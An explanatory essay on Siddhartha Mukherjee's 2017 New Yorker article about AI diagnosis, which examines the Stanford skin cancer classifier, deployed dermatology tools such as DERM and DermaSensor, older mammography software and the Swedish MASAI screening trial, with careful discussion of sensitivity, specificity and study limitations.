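# Siddhartha Mukherjee's "A.I. Versus M.D." (The New Yorker, 2017) and its forecast about radiologists

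## What the article argues

*A.I. Versus M.D.* (2017) is an article by Siddhartha Mukherjee about what happens to medicine when software begins to make diagnoses. Mukherjee is a cancer physician at Columbia University whose first book, *The Emperor of All Maladies*, a history of cancer, won a Pulitzer Prize. *The New Yorker* published the article online in late March 2017 and printed it in the 3 April issue under the title "The Algorithm Will See You Now". A blog post, *A fascinating piece from Siddhartha Mukherjee* (Jayakumar, 2017), quoted a passage from it in March.

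Mukherjee asks how doctors learn to diagnose, and whether a machine could learn the same thing. He relies mostly on reporting, watching doctors at work and talking to two computer scientists who build learning software. Roughly, he concludes that computers could already store medical facts and were quickly learning to recognize disease as specialists do, but did not understand causes, which he thinks medical progress depends on.

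### The stroke that looked "funny"

The article opens with residents, or doctors in training, at Columbia who are learning to find early strokes on CT scans, which are X-ray images of the brain in slices. A stroke may change the scan very little in its first hours. One resident notices an area but can say only that it "looks funny". Follow-up scans show a stroke developing there. Harriet Hall, a retired family physician who reviewed the article for Science-Based Medicine, reports that the resident could not have found the spot by following any set of rules and that the process was partly subconscious.

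Mukherjee contrasts this with the method he learned in medical school. The student collects facts from the patient's history and physical examination, lists the possible causes, weighs how likely each one is, and then orders tests to confirm or reject the leading candidate. Experienced doctors often skip these steps. He compares their diagnoses to recognizing a rhinoceros, which nobody does by ruling out the other large animals.

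The stroke story is weak evidence about skill because it includes only one correct call. A resident who thought many scans looked funny would also catch a stroke now and then, and the story doesn't include a count of the healthy brains that looked funny too.

Medicine has two standard measures of diagnostic accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a doctor or a program sorts 100 photographs of moles, of which 20 show melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and 80 show harmless moles. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test correctly flags, so flagging 18 of the 20 melanomas gives a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a test correctly clears, so clearing 64 of the 80 harmless moles gives a specificity of 80%. The other 16 harmless moles are false alarms.

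Sensitivity or specificity alone is nearly worthless, since a reader who flags every photograph has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Even when both figures stay the same, a reader raises more false alarms for each cancer found if the disease is rare. Among 1,000 moles with 10 melanomas, a reader with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would find 9 cancers and raise 198 false alarms.

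### Rules and examples

Mukherjee uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how" to describe what the resident has and the textbook lacks. "Knowing that" is knowledge of facts and rules that a person can write down, and "knowing how" is skill. Mukherjee returned to the distinction years later in a keynote to the Radiological Society of North America, the main American body for doctors who interpret medical images. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Siddhartha Mukherjee points to problems in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that he asked the audience to imagine teaching a child to ride a bicycle from a manual that gives the pressure for each pedal. Parents instead show the child how to ride, and the child practises.

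The article's central argument applies the distinction to software. Older diagnostic programs followed rules written by programmers. *Artificial intelligence powers digital medicine* gives the example of melanoma detection, for which a programmer would write instructions for measuring asymmetry and ragged borders. The program could do only what those instructions covered. Much of the software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms worked this way. According to HealthManagement's summary of the article, *AI Systems 'Augment' Human Diagnosticians*, Mukherjee points out that such a program performs no better after three thousand X-rays than after four, and that using such programs in breast screening led to more biopsies but fewer detections of small invasive cancers.

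A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. The network receives a photograph of a mole as a list of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. Every unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for "malignant".

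The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores are useless. Programmers train the network by showing it photographs for which someone has supplied the right answer, called a label. After a wrong score, an automatic procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This is repeated with many thousands of photographs, often several times over. *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Public Health* also describes training as repeated adjustment of the weights, with no new rules from a programmer. Finally, the programmers test the network on pictures it wasn't trained on, since it can do well on its training pictures simply by memorising them. A program that assigns inputs to categories in this way is called a classifier, and the method is called deep learning when the network has many layers.

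Mukherjee draws on a phone conversation with Sebastian Thrun, a former director of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Thrun wanted to outperform the first diagnostic programs with one that learned instead of following rules. In a passage that Jayakumar quotes, Mukherjee describes this as a move from "knowing that" to "knowing how". Thrun and his colleagues had trained a network on thousands of pictures of skin lesions, and it scored somewhat higher than expert dermatologists on a test.

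The parallel between the network and the resident is very good on one point, because neither can state the rule behind an answer. What the network has learned is spread across many weights, and no single weight stands for "ragged border". Hall compares this to recognising an aunt at once without being able to tell anyone else what to look for. But a resident who can't explain a spot can still investigate it, by ordering another scan or asking when the weakness in the patient's arm began, while a classifier only produces a score. Most of the rest of the article builds on this difference.

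### Hinton's case and a radiologist's reply

The other computer scientist is Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a pioneer of deep learning who had personal reasons to care about diagnosis. Doctors found advanced pancreatic cancer in his wife, and they told his son he had melanoma before a biopsy showed a much less serious skin cancer. Pearson quotes Mukherjee's account in *AI think piece*, a notice for the medical imaging trade. "We can do better," Hinton tells Mukherjee. "Why not let machines help us?"

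Hinton's general principle, as quoted by the blogger Donnelly, is that deep learning will solve any classification problem for which there is a lot of data. He lists X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans first, and says the same methods might later read Pap smears, listen to heart sounds or predict relapses in psychiatric patients. From this he forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and advised that hospitals should stop training them.

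Angela Lignelli-Dipple, then chief of neuroradiology at Columbia, answers him by saying that radiologists do more than yes-or-no classification. A radiologist looking for the clot behind a stroke may also notice a small bleed elsewhere, which would make a clot-dissolving drug disastrous, or an unsuspected tumour that has not yet caused symptoms.

This is a strong objection to any program that answers one question about one kind of picture, but it is weaker against Hinton's principle. Spotting a small bleed or a tumour is also a classification problem, so one could train a program to do either, given enough labelled scans. The dispute then depends on how many things a radiologist might notice and whether enough examples exist of the rare ones. Those are empirical questions that the article could not settle in 2017.

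Thrun's position is milder than Hinton's. He expects software to strengthen doctors as the telephone strengthened the voice, and he insists that it will not replace dermatologists or radiologists. HealthManagement based its headline on this view, as though it were the article's main point. Pearson, however, noted that Mukherjee reports the idea but doesn't treat it as conclusive. Pearson is right, and I think most readers would agree once they reach the part about the dermatologist.

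### Knowing why

Mukherjee spends time with a busy dermatologist. One patient has seborrheic dermatitis, a common scaly rash, on his face. She identifies it at once. "The question is why it appeared now," she tells him, and why it is getting worse. She asks about hair products and stress in the family. The man says he has just lost his job, and she advises him to keep a diary so they can look for a link.

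Watching such encounters, Mukherjee decides that their most powerful element was "a third realm of knowledge: knowing why", distinct from knowing the facts and recognising the pattern. Hinton had compared diagnosticians, human or artificial, to baseball players, who can catch a ball without being able to explain its flight, and medical researchers to physicists, who can explain it. Mukherjee finds this division convenient and suspects that something would be lost in it. He sums up his argument in its best-known line, "The algorithm can solve a case. It cannot build a case." Hinton concedes that a deep-learning system has no explanatory power, and that more powerful systems can become more opaque.

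"Why" covers several different questions in this argument. A doctor may want to know why a program classified a mole as malignant, a patient why a rash appeared this month, and a researcher what causes the disease in general. A program that displayed every step of its reasoning would answer the doctor's question but might not answer the other two, because a feature can predict a disease without causing it.

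After the magazine declined to print a letter about the article, Nick (2017) posted it on a blog as *Machine Learning and Clinical Decision Making*. Nick accepts that many deep-learning programs are black boxes, but argues that predictive models need not be, and that some methods let clinicians see how they work and where they fail. This is a fair correction if the problem is trust, but it does not answer Mukherjee's point about causes.

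Alan Rockoff, a dermatologist in Brookline, Massachusetts, responded more sharply to the other dermatologist's question. In a column for a medical newspaper, he argues that asking why often leads people to causes that aren't real. Eczema and hives come and go by themselves, and patients who keep diaries fill them with sushi dinners and discarded detergents. One patient blamed penicillin for hives that lasted six weeks after the last dose. Rockoff adds that even a correct answer may not help much, since a doctor who traces a rash to stress can't prevent the layoff that caused it.

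Rockoff's objection seriously weakens the example Mukherjee chose. When one patient has a fluctuating rash and dozens of daily exposures, something will always have happened just before a flare. The objection weakens the larger claim less, because researchers can test a suspected cause in ways that a diary doesn't allow. Mukherjee drew on those methods later in 2017, in an interview for AAMCNews' *Medicine at the Crossroads of Technology and Humanity*, where "knowing why" includes understanding mechanisms and designing experiments and clinical trials, along with understanding human beings. He is also more cheerful in the interview than in the article. He says machines will take over more of the "how" and leave doctors the "why", which is close to the division of labour that had troubled him in the spring.

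### What worries Mukherjee

Hall's practical worries include how hospitals will fit the software into their work, what it will cost, and who will be liable when a program misses a diagnosis.

Mukherjee also raises the concern that doctors who rely on the software may never develop the eye that the stroke resident was developing. He compares this to a parent's fear that a child with a spell-checker will not learn to spell, and to drivers who grow less alert when the car assists them. He calls this "automation bias." Researchers more often use that term for the narrower error of accepting a machine's suggestion against one's own better evidence, which a doctor could do without having lost any skill.

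His last worry is that there may be fewer chance discoveries if software examines scans and patients in place of doctors. Advances in understanding a disease have often begun with a doctor who noticed something odd in a patient. The worry is plausible, but software could also lead to more discoveries. Five months after the article, and without reference to it, Hainc, Federau and colleagues (2017) proposed in *The Bright, Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Future of Neuroimaging Reading* that software might, for example, link the texture of a tumour on a scan to how long patients survived, or identify subtypes of a disease that no doctor had separated. Their evidence at that point was modest. In one project they cite, a program analysed a million CT scans and found that bone density falls with age, which they admit was unsurprising. They also wanted humans to stay involved to catch the program's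 errors.

### Is "machine versus doctor" the wrong contest?

In June 2017 two Stanford physicians, Jonathan Chen and Steven Asch, published a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on inflated hopes for machine learning. It bears directly on Mukherjee's title, though it was not a reply to him. Chen and Asch wrote that whether such systems are "smarter" than doctors makes for a stimulating debate but is "largely irrelevant". Fierce Healthcare's *Stanford researchers bring expectations for AI back down to earth* reports that they wanted medicine to combine doctors and software, and to judge the software against the care doctors actually deliver. They noted that doctors grossly misjudge how often a positive screening test for a rare disease is right (the 198 false alarms above show how easily that happens) and overestimate patients' life expectancy by a factor of three.

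Chen gave the reasoning in an interview with Black (2017), in *Stanford's Jonathan H. Chen on Predictive AI, Medicine, and Hype*. When colleagues admired a new score that predicted which children in intensive care would die, Chen asked whether it would save any of them. Doctors may already know what an accurate prediction shows, or may be unable to change it. Even a useful prediction has to reach someone who knows what to do with it, can persuade the patient, and follows up. Chen called this the last mile and thought it was the hardest part.

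Mukherjee had already answered part of this objection. His title sets A.I. against doctors, and in the skin cancer test at the centre of the article, a program and dermatologists compete for a score. But he also lets Thrun argue for A.I. as an assistant and Lignelli-Dipple explain what a score leaves out. His ending draws on the Greek root of "diagnosis", which means "knowing apart". He writes that algorithms will keep getting better at this, but that in medicine perhaps "the ultimate rewards come from knowing together". *The Machine Will See You Now*, a post on the investor's blog AVC, quotes this ending.

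Mukherjee says much less about Chen's last mile. According to Hall, Mukherjee asks how software will enter medical practice but leaves the question open. A reader in 2017 would have learned from the article that a program could match specialists at classifying pictures of skin, but would have had little idea whether this had made any patient better off.

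## The Stanford skin cancer classifier

The program that Sebastian Thrun described to Mukherjee was presented in a paper that *Nature* published online in January 2017, two months before the article. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) trained one network on pictures of skin and compared its answers with those of dermatologists. Most earlier skin programs had learned from fewer than a thousand images. The Stanford team collected 129,450, covering 2,032 diseases, from 18 online collections and the university's hospital. Nearly all were ordinary photographs, which vary in zoom, angle and lighting. The other 3,374 came from a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier that dermatologists hold against the skin.

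### How the network learned

Even 129,450 pictures are few for a network with millions of weights, so the team started with Inception v3, a network Google had designed to recognise objects, whose weights had already been trained on about 1.28 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Much of what such a network learns to detect, such as edges, colours and textures, is also useful for classifying moles. The team replaced the last layer, which scored the everyday categories, with one for skin disease and continued training all the layers, a method called transfer learning. They also rotated, cropped and flipped each picture to produce hundreds of variants, since a mole has no fixed orientation.

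They then chose the categories to train on. Some of the 2,032 diseases had too few pictures to learn from, while a category as broad as "malignant" includes diseases that look very different. Dermatologists had arranged the diseases in a tree with three main branches (benign lesions, malignant lesions, and conditions such as rashes that are not growths), which divide repeatedly down to single diseases. A short algorithm starts at the top and counts the images in each branch. If a branch holds fewer than 1,000, the whole branch becomes one training class. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the count on its smaller branches. This produced 757 classes, with rare diseases grouped with their nearest relatives in the tree.

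A doctor rarely needs 757 separate probabilities, so the program adds them up within broader categories. In the paper's illustration, the training classes under "benign" receive probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, which add up to a 0.6 probability that the lesion is benign. The network trained on 757 classes sorted 72.1% of images correctly into three broad categories, compared with 69.4% for a network trained directly on those three.

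### Two kinds of test

That 72.1% is also the network's score in its best-known comparison with doctors. Two dermatologists sorted 180 of the images into the same three categories and got about 66% right. With nine categories, the scores were nearly equal, at 55.4% for the network and 53.3% and 55.0% for the dermatologists.

Reviews of Mukherjee's article repeat the figures of 72% and 66%, but these figures are the weaker part of the evidence. The test included only two dermatologists, and many of the "right" answers were other dermatologists' opinions, without a biopsy (a tissue sample examined under a microscope) to confirm them. A doctor who gave the correct diagnosis when the label was wrong would have lost a point. Esteva and colleagues call this measure "inconclusive" and take it only as a sign that the network had learned something relevant.

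For their main test, the Stanford researchers used three sets of images, all with biopsy results. They asked more than twenty dermatologists whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion, or reassure the patient.

| Task | Malignant images | Benign images | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common skin cancers (carcinomas) or harmless growths, photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 |
| Melanomas or harmless moles, photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
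| Melanomas or harmless moles, dermoscope images | 71 | 40 | 21 |

For each image the network produces a probability of malignancy, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a result counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against specificity for every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a curve. The area under it is a single number, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's area exceeded 0.91 in all three tests, so it ranked such a pair correctly more than nine times in ten. On larger sets of 707, 225 and 1,010 images, which the dermatologists did not judge, the area changed by less than 0.03.

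Each dermatologist answered only yes or no, so each appears on the plot as a single point. Most of the points lay below the network's curve. For each of those doctors, the network had a threshold at which it would have caught as many cancers with fewer false alarms.

The plots also show the dermatologists' average, which is a less fair comparison because averaging can make doctors look less skilled than they are. If a cautious doctor has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and an equally skilled but more relaxed one has 60% and 95%, their average is 77.5% on both measures. Yet either might reach 85% on both by being moderately cautious. Averaging alone doesn't explain the result, since most individual dermatologists' points were also below the curve, but the paper's wording, that the network performed "on par" with the experts, seems about right.

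### Why this is not clinical performance

The area under the curve does not depend on how common cancer is, but the chance that a positive result is correct does. In the earlier example of 1,000 moles with 10 melanomas, there were 9 cancers found and 198 false alarms, so about 4% of positive results were correct. If a hypothetical program with the same 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity examined 1,000 lesions, a quarter of them cancer, as in the Stanford melanoma photographs, it would flag 225 of the 250 cancers and 150 of the 750 harmless lesions. Of its 375 positive results, 60% would be correct.

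Real clinics vary between such extremes. In Britain, only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the health service on what to use. At that rate, about 22% of the invented program's positive results would be correct. In the Stanford dermoscope test, by contrast, 64% of the images showed cancer.

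The calculation assumes that specificity stays at 80% everywhere, but it may not. All the harmless lesions in the Stanford test had been biopsied, presumably because a doctor was worried about them, and the freckles of the general public should be easier to classify. In other ways, the test was easier than work in a clinic. The team removed blurry and distant pictures. They also knew whether each image showed a growth of pigment cells or of the surface skin, which nobody supplies with a new patient, and used only the network's scores for that type of growth. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that dermatologists use more than the picture of one lesion, and asked for further research in real clinics.

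### False cues and missing skin tones

The basic finding held up, as other groups later got similar results with their own networks. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, lists one comparison in which the network had 82.3% sensitivity and 77.9% specificity, against 67.2% and 62.2% for dermatologists. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, a 2019 paper on melanoma images, said that nobody could reproduce the Stanford result itself because the team had not released its data or used a public benchmark. That is a little too harsh, since the Stanford paper refers readers to two image archives for its test sets, but the training data stayed private.

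In 2018, members of the Stanford group reported that their network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors often lay a small ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so rulers appeared more often with cancers in the training photographs, and training rewarded the network for using them. The 2017 paper had included only nine heat maps of the pixels that most affected the network's score. These seemed to show that the background had little influence.

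In 2021, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, ran "stress tests" on other melanoma networks. HealthExec's *Skin cancer AI not quite ready for clinical primetime* reports that programs that had matched dermatologists in earlier tests did poorly on real-world photographs. The following year, Stanford dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou and her colleagues tested several classifiers on biopsied lesions from patients chosen for diversity and found that they performed markedly worse on dark skin.

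These failures occurred in an older generation of programs, but data on dark skin are still scarce. NICE noted in 2025 that in two of the main studies of the leading British product, 0% and 1% of the participants had black skin. This is partly because skin cancer is much rarer in people with dark skin, so even a large study includes few cases.

Between March 2023 and August 2025, physicians took a newer test with a more realistic mixture of lesions. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians worked through a pool of 1,117 standardised cases. PanDerm, a large general-purpose network for skin images, did better than the less experienced clinicians but worse than the experts. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports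 that experts choosing among nine categories had an accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 65.9% for physicians on average.

Both headlines omit half the result. PanDerm scored best on the simpler question of benign or malignant, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. Its specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of only about 70%. The physicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, which most patients in a clinic would probably want.

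### What happened to the Stanford system

The Stanford network appears never to have reached patients, though its developers had hoped it would. Andre Esteva told Medical Xpress (2017) that "everyone will have a supercomputer in their pockets," and the team expected the move to smartphones to be relatively easy once they had tested the program in clinics. By July 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared only two AI products for detecting skin cancer, neither of them Stanford's, and no app for consumers. The makers of one, MelaFind, had already withdrawn it because too few dermatologists wanted it.

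Justin Ko, a dermatologist and co-author of the Stanford paper, explained the delay to Medscape in 2023. He said radiologists had stored their images in standard formats for decades, while many dermatology practices had little data to train a program on. No one knew, either, what patients, or doctors with little training in dermatology, would do with a program's answer. Researchers in Oregon had tried to collect training images for a diagnostic program through an app, released in 2015, that asked the public for photographs of moles, but many users did not want their pictures used for research or never sent in their biopsy results. Ko also warned against setting the standard so high that no product could meet it, because waiting also harms patients who can't get to a specialist.

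### DERM in the British health service

Other companies' products did reach patients. The most autonomous is DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics. A trained staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope lens, and the software assigns it to one of seven types, choosing the most dangerous if the lesion has features of several. A dermatologist reviews the case if the software classifies the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer. If the result is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture.

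In May 2025 NICE approved DERM for three years on condition that the company and hospitals collect more evidence, and its last review, in March 2026, left the recommendations unchanged. A clinician must still check the result for patients with black or brown skin. The evidence came partly from prospective studies, which enrol patients as they arrive instead of using stored pictures. In one, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from images caught 97.0%, with nearly equal specificity. In another, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients face to face caught 93.8%, but DERM cleared 45.0% of the harmless lesions, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. Neither study was designed to show that DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. About a quarter of referred lesions are unsuitable for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles.

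The software has improved between versions. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas and colleagues (2023) reported results from two hospital trusts. The older version cleared 41 to 49% of non-cancerous lesions, and the newer one cleared 70 to 73%. Both caught at least 96% of cancers.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a trust in Greater Manchester, based on the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there, from November 2024. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists, but its specificity was 21%, compared with 61%. It identified the exact disease in only 28.6% of biopsied cases, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists.

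These percentages cover only lesions that were biopsied, which distorts the results for both DERM and the dermatologists. A dermatologist had already found the harmless lesions in this group suspicious, and those that the hospital discharged early were not counted, so 21% greatly understates how often DERM clears a harmless lesion in general. The dermatologists were marked as missing a cancer whenever it was not the first diagnosis on their form, even though they had ordered the biopsy that found it.

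The trust had a dermatologist check every discharge that DERM proposed, and the checks uncovered four cancers that DERM had called benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which seldom spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

Whether they are right depends on what the dermatologists would otherwise do with their time. NICE cites an estimate that a human check raises sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. But England is short of dermatologists, and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that 120,000 people referred in 2023/24 did not learn within the 28-day standard whether they had cancer. Some of them had cancer. A check that catches a few more cancers among the discharged patients could delay the diagnosis of others, and nobody has yet measured which effect is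 larger.

The health service is moving toward autonomy anyway. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that all 18 trusts in the region, which serve another 9 million people, are starting to use DERM this autumn, joining 25 that already had it. The company's monitoring data put DERM's "benign" results at 99.5% correct. At a cancer rate of 6%, a program that called every lesion benign would be right 94% of the time, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. The company also says DERM finds about 98% of cancers, which is more informative.

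### DermaSensor and the phone apps

The main American product, DermaSensor, is a handheld device that shines light into the skin and classifies the pattern that scatters back, rather than a photograph. The FDA (2024) authorised it for doctors who are not skin cancer specialists, to help them decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over. They may use it only as a second opinion on a lesion they already find suspicious.

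*Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* reports that in the device's main trial, at 22 primary care centres, it flagged 95.5% of cancers, while the primary care doctors caught 83%. Its specificity was 20.7%. DermaSensor reports 224 cancers among 1,579 biopsied lesions, so the device flagged about 214 cancers and 1,075 harmless lesions. About one in six positive results was correct, compared with 96.6% of negative results. OncoTherapy Network reports that, in a separate analysis by skin type, sensitivity was 96% for lighter skin and 92% for darker skin, though the darker-skin group had only 48 cancers.

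Choosing a threshold this low is defensible for a device that only advises on referral. When researchers asked more than 2,300 British patients, GPs and members of the public to choose between hypothetical AI tools, avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, according to the University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026). But dermatologists have to see the extra patients who are referred. There is also little evidence that AI assistance improves doctors' diagnoses. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found only one randomised trial of AI assistance for skin tumours, in which non-expert doctors were right 53.9% of the time with AI and 43.8% without.

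Esteva's idea of a phone that checks its owner's skin is now technically close. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced certification for a version of DERM that works on a standard smartphone. The best evidence on whether such apps help comes from a Dutch trial of a different app among nearly 20,000 members of a health insurance plan. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that people with free access to the app were no more likely than the control group to receive a skin cancer diagnosis within a year, but visited doctors more often about harmless lesions. The lead researcher, Marlies Wakkee of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had expected the app to find more cancers. She suggested that people in the control group may have been unusually motivated to see a doctor about suspicious growths. If so, the app might do more for people who would otherwise ignore a changing mole, but the trial does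 not show this.

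## Do machines now read scans better than radiologists?

Hinton predicted that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" in five or perhaps ten years. He told Mukherjee that this was "just completely obvious", and that he had said the same at a hospital, where it was not well received. He made the forecast most famously at a 2016 conference in Toronto, and there is a video of it. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls Hinton also advising people to stop training radiologists. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with him, and neither objected.

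Gans points out that the prediction lay within Hinton's expertise, while the advice depended on many things that did not. The prediction can therefore be judged separately from the advice. Hinton's five years ran out in 2021 and his ten in 2026, counting from the conference. The ten years last until spring 2027 if counted from Mukherjee's article.

"Do better" could mean outscoring radiologists on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases), catching more disease among real patients, or doing either across everything a radiologist reads in a week. Hinton's forecast soon came true in the first sense. CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, came out in 2017 and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But radiologists had already seen software do well in tests and then disappoint in clinics.

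### Computer-aided mammography

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, the older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Early tests were encouraging. In one, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women who later turned out to have cancer. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it. They also would have recalled more of the healthy women, 16.9% without the software and 23.9% with it.

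Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for the software in 2001. Use of the software with digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

By then Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues had studied ordinary practice at 43 clinics in three states, seven of which used the software, between 1998 and 2002. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, biopsies rose by 19.7%, and the cancer detection rate did not change. With that drop in specificity, false alarms among 1,000 women without cancer would rise from 98 to 128.

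Mukherjee writes that the software also led to fewer detections of small invasive cancers. Fenton's team drew a milder conclusion, that there was no clear benefit rather than a loss. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* quotes them as writing that the extra biopsies were "not clearly associated with improved detection of invasive breast cancer".

Seven clinics is a small sample, and Fenton's team asked for larger studies. Those studies followed, and their results were no better for the software. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, in which recalls rose slightly where centres adopted the software and sensitivity stayed the same. A third study covered 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, according to *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying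 particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, and specificity was almost identical. Medicare stopped paying the extra fee in 2018.

### How doctors came to lean on the prompts

Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram first, then look at the software's marks and reconsider. If everyone had worked this way, a missing mark could have done no harm, because the radiologist would already have formed an opinion.

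Mousa describes a 2004 trial that suggests doctors did not work this way. Twenty breast screening specialists read mammograms with the prompts switched on, and a different group read the same films without them. The first group identified barely half of the cancers, and the second identified 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark, perhaps because many doctors assumed an unmarked film was clean. Differences between the two groups of readers may account for some of the gap, but they would not easily explain why it was widest for unmarked cancers. A 2011 review that Mousa also cites found that clinicians who received wrong advice from a system were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than colleagues who received none.

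In the 120-case test, the software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked something in 82% of the healthy women. It marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31 women who had one. These cancers were hard to find, since an earlier screening had missed all of them. Still, a doctor who relies on the software will order needless biopsies because of false marks and miss cancers it left unmarked. Together, these errors could produce roughly what Fenton's team saw, with more biopsies but no increase in cancers found.

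### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

Deep learning replaced the fixed rules, but a deep-learning tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data, according to Mousa.

One cause is overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training scans that don't recur elsewhere. Hospitals also use different scanners and settings, and record their data differently. If one hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network trained there could learn to associate the look of that machine's images with pneumonia, much as the Stanford network associated rulers with cancer. It would score well there, but not at a hospital that used portable machines for everyone.

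Developers also tend to leave blurred, dark or ambiguous scans out of their training data, so the network trains on few of the cases that doctors find hardest. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they make in the image. Developers could catch more of these errors by testing at several hospitals, but among the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital.

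Testing a program on several groups of patients can reveal that its results vary, but does not stop them from varying. Jeff Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (October 2026) describes a program trained on 18,471 prostate scans and then tested on three outside groups of patients. The area under the curve was quite stable, between 0.84 and 0.89 in all three groups, but the results differed more when the researchers fixed a threshold. In a Swedish screening group, the program found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists had, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In a smaller screening group, it cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19% and found about as many significant cancers. A hospital that bought this program could not know beforehand which of these results to expect. Anindo Saha, who led the study, and his colleagues describe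 the program's performance as comparable to that of radiologists, and recommend that every site check it locally and keep monitoring it.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence from real patients again concerns mammograms. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each one. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the standard double reading or a system in which software decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

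The software was Transpara, a commercial product from ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. It gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots, as the older programs had.

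| | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the software group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and no increase in false alarms. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society, not the software's maker, funded the trial.

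The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers set out to show that the new system was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did. The trial does not establish the 12% reduction that many news reports attributed to the software, because a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance. Plausible results range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

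Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the software group and 355 in the other. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the 65 extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and finding a harmless cancer raises the sensitivity figure as much as finding a deadly one.

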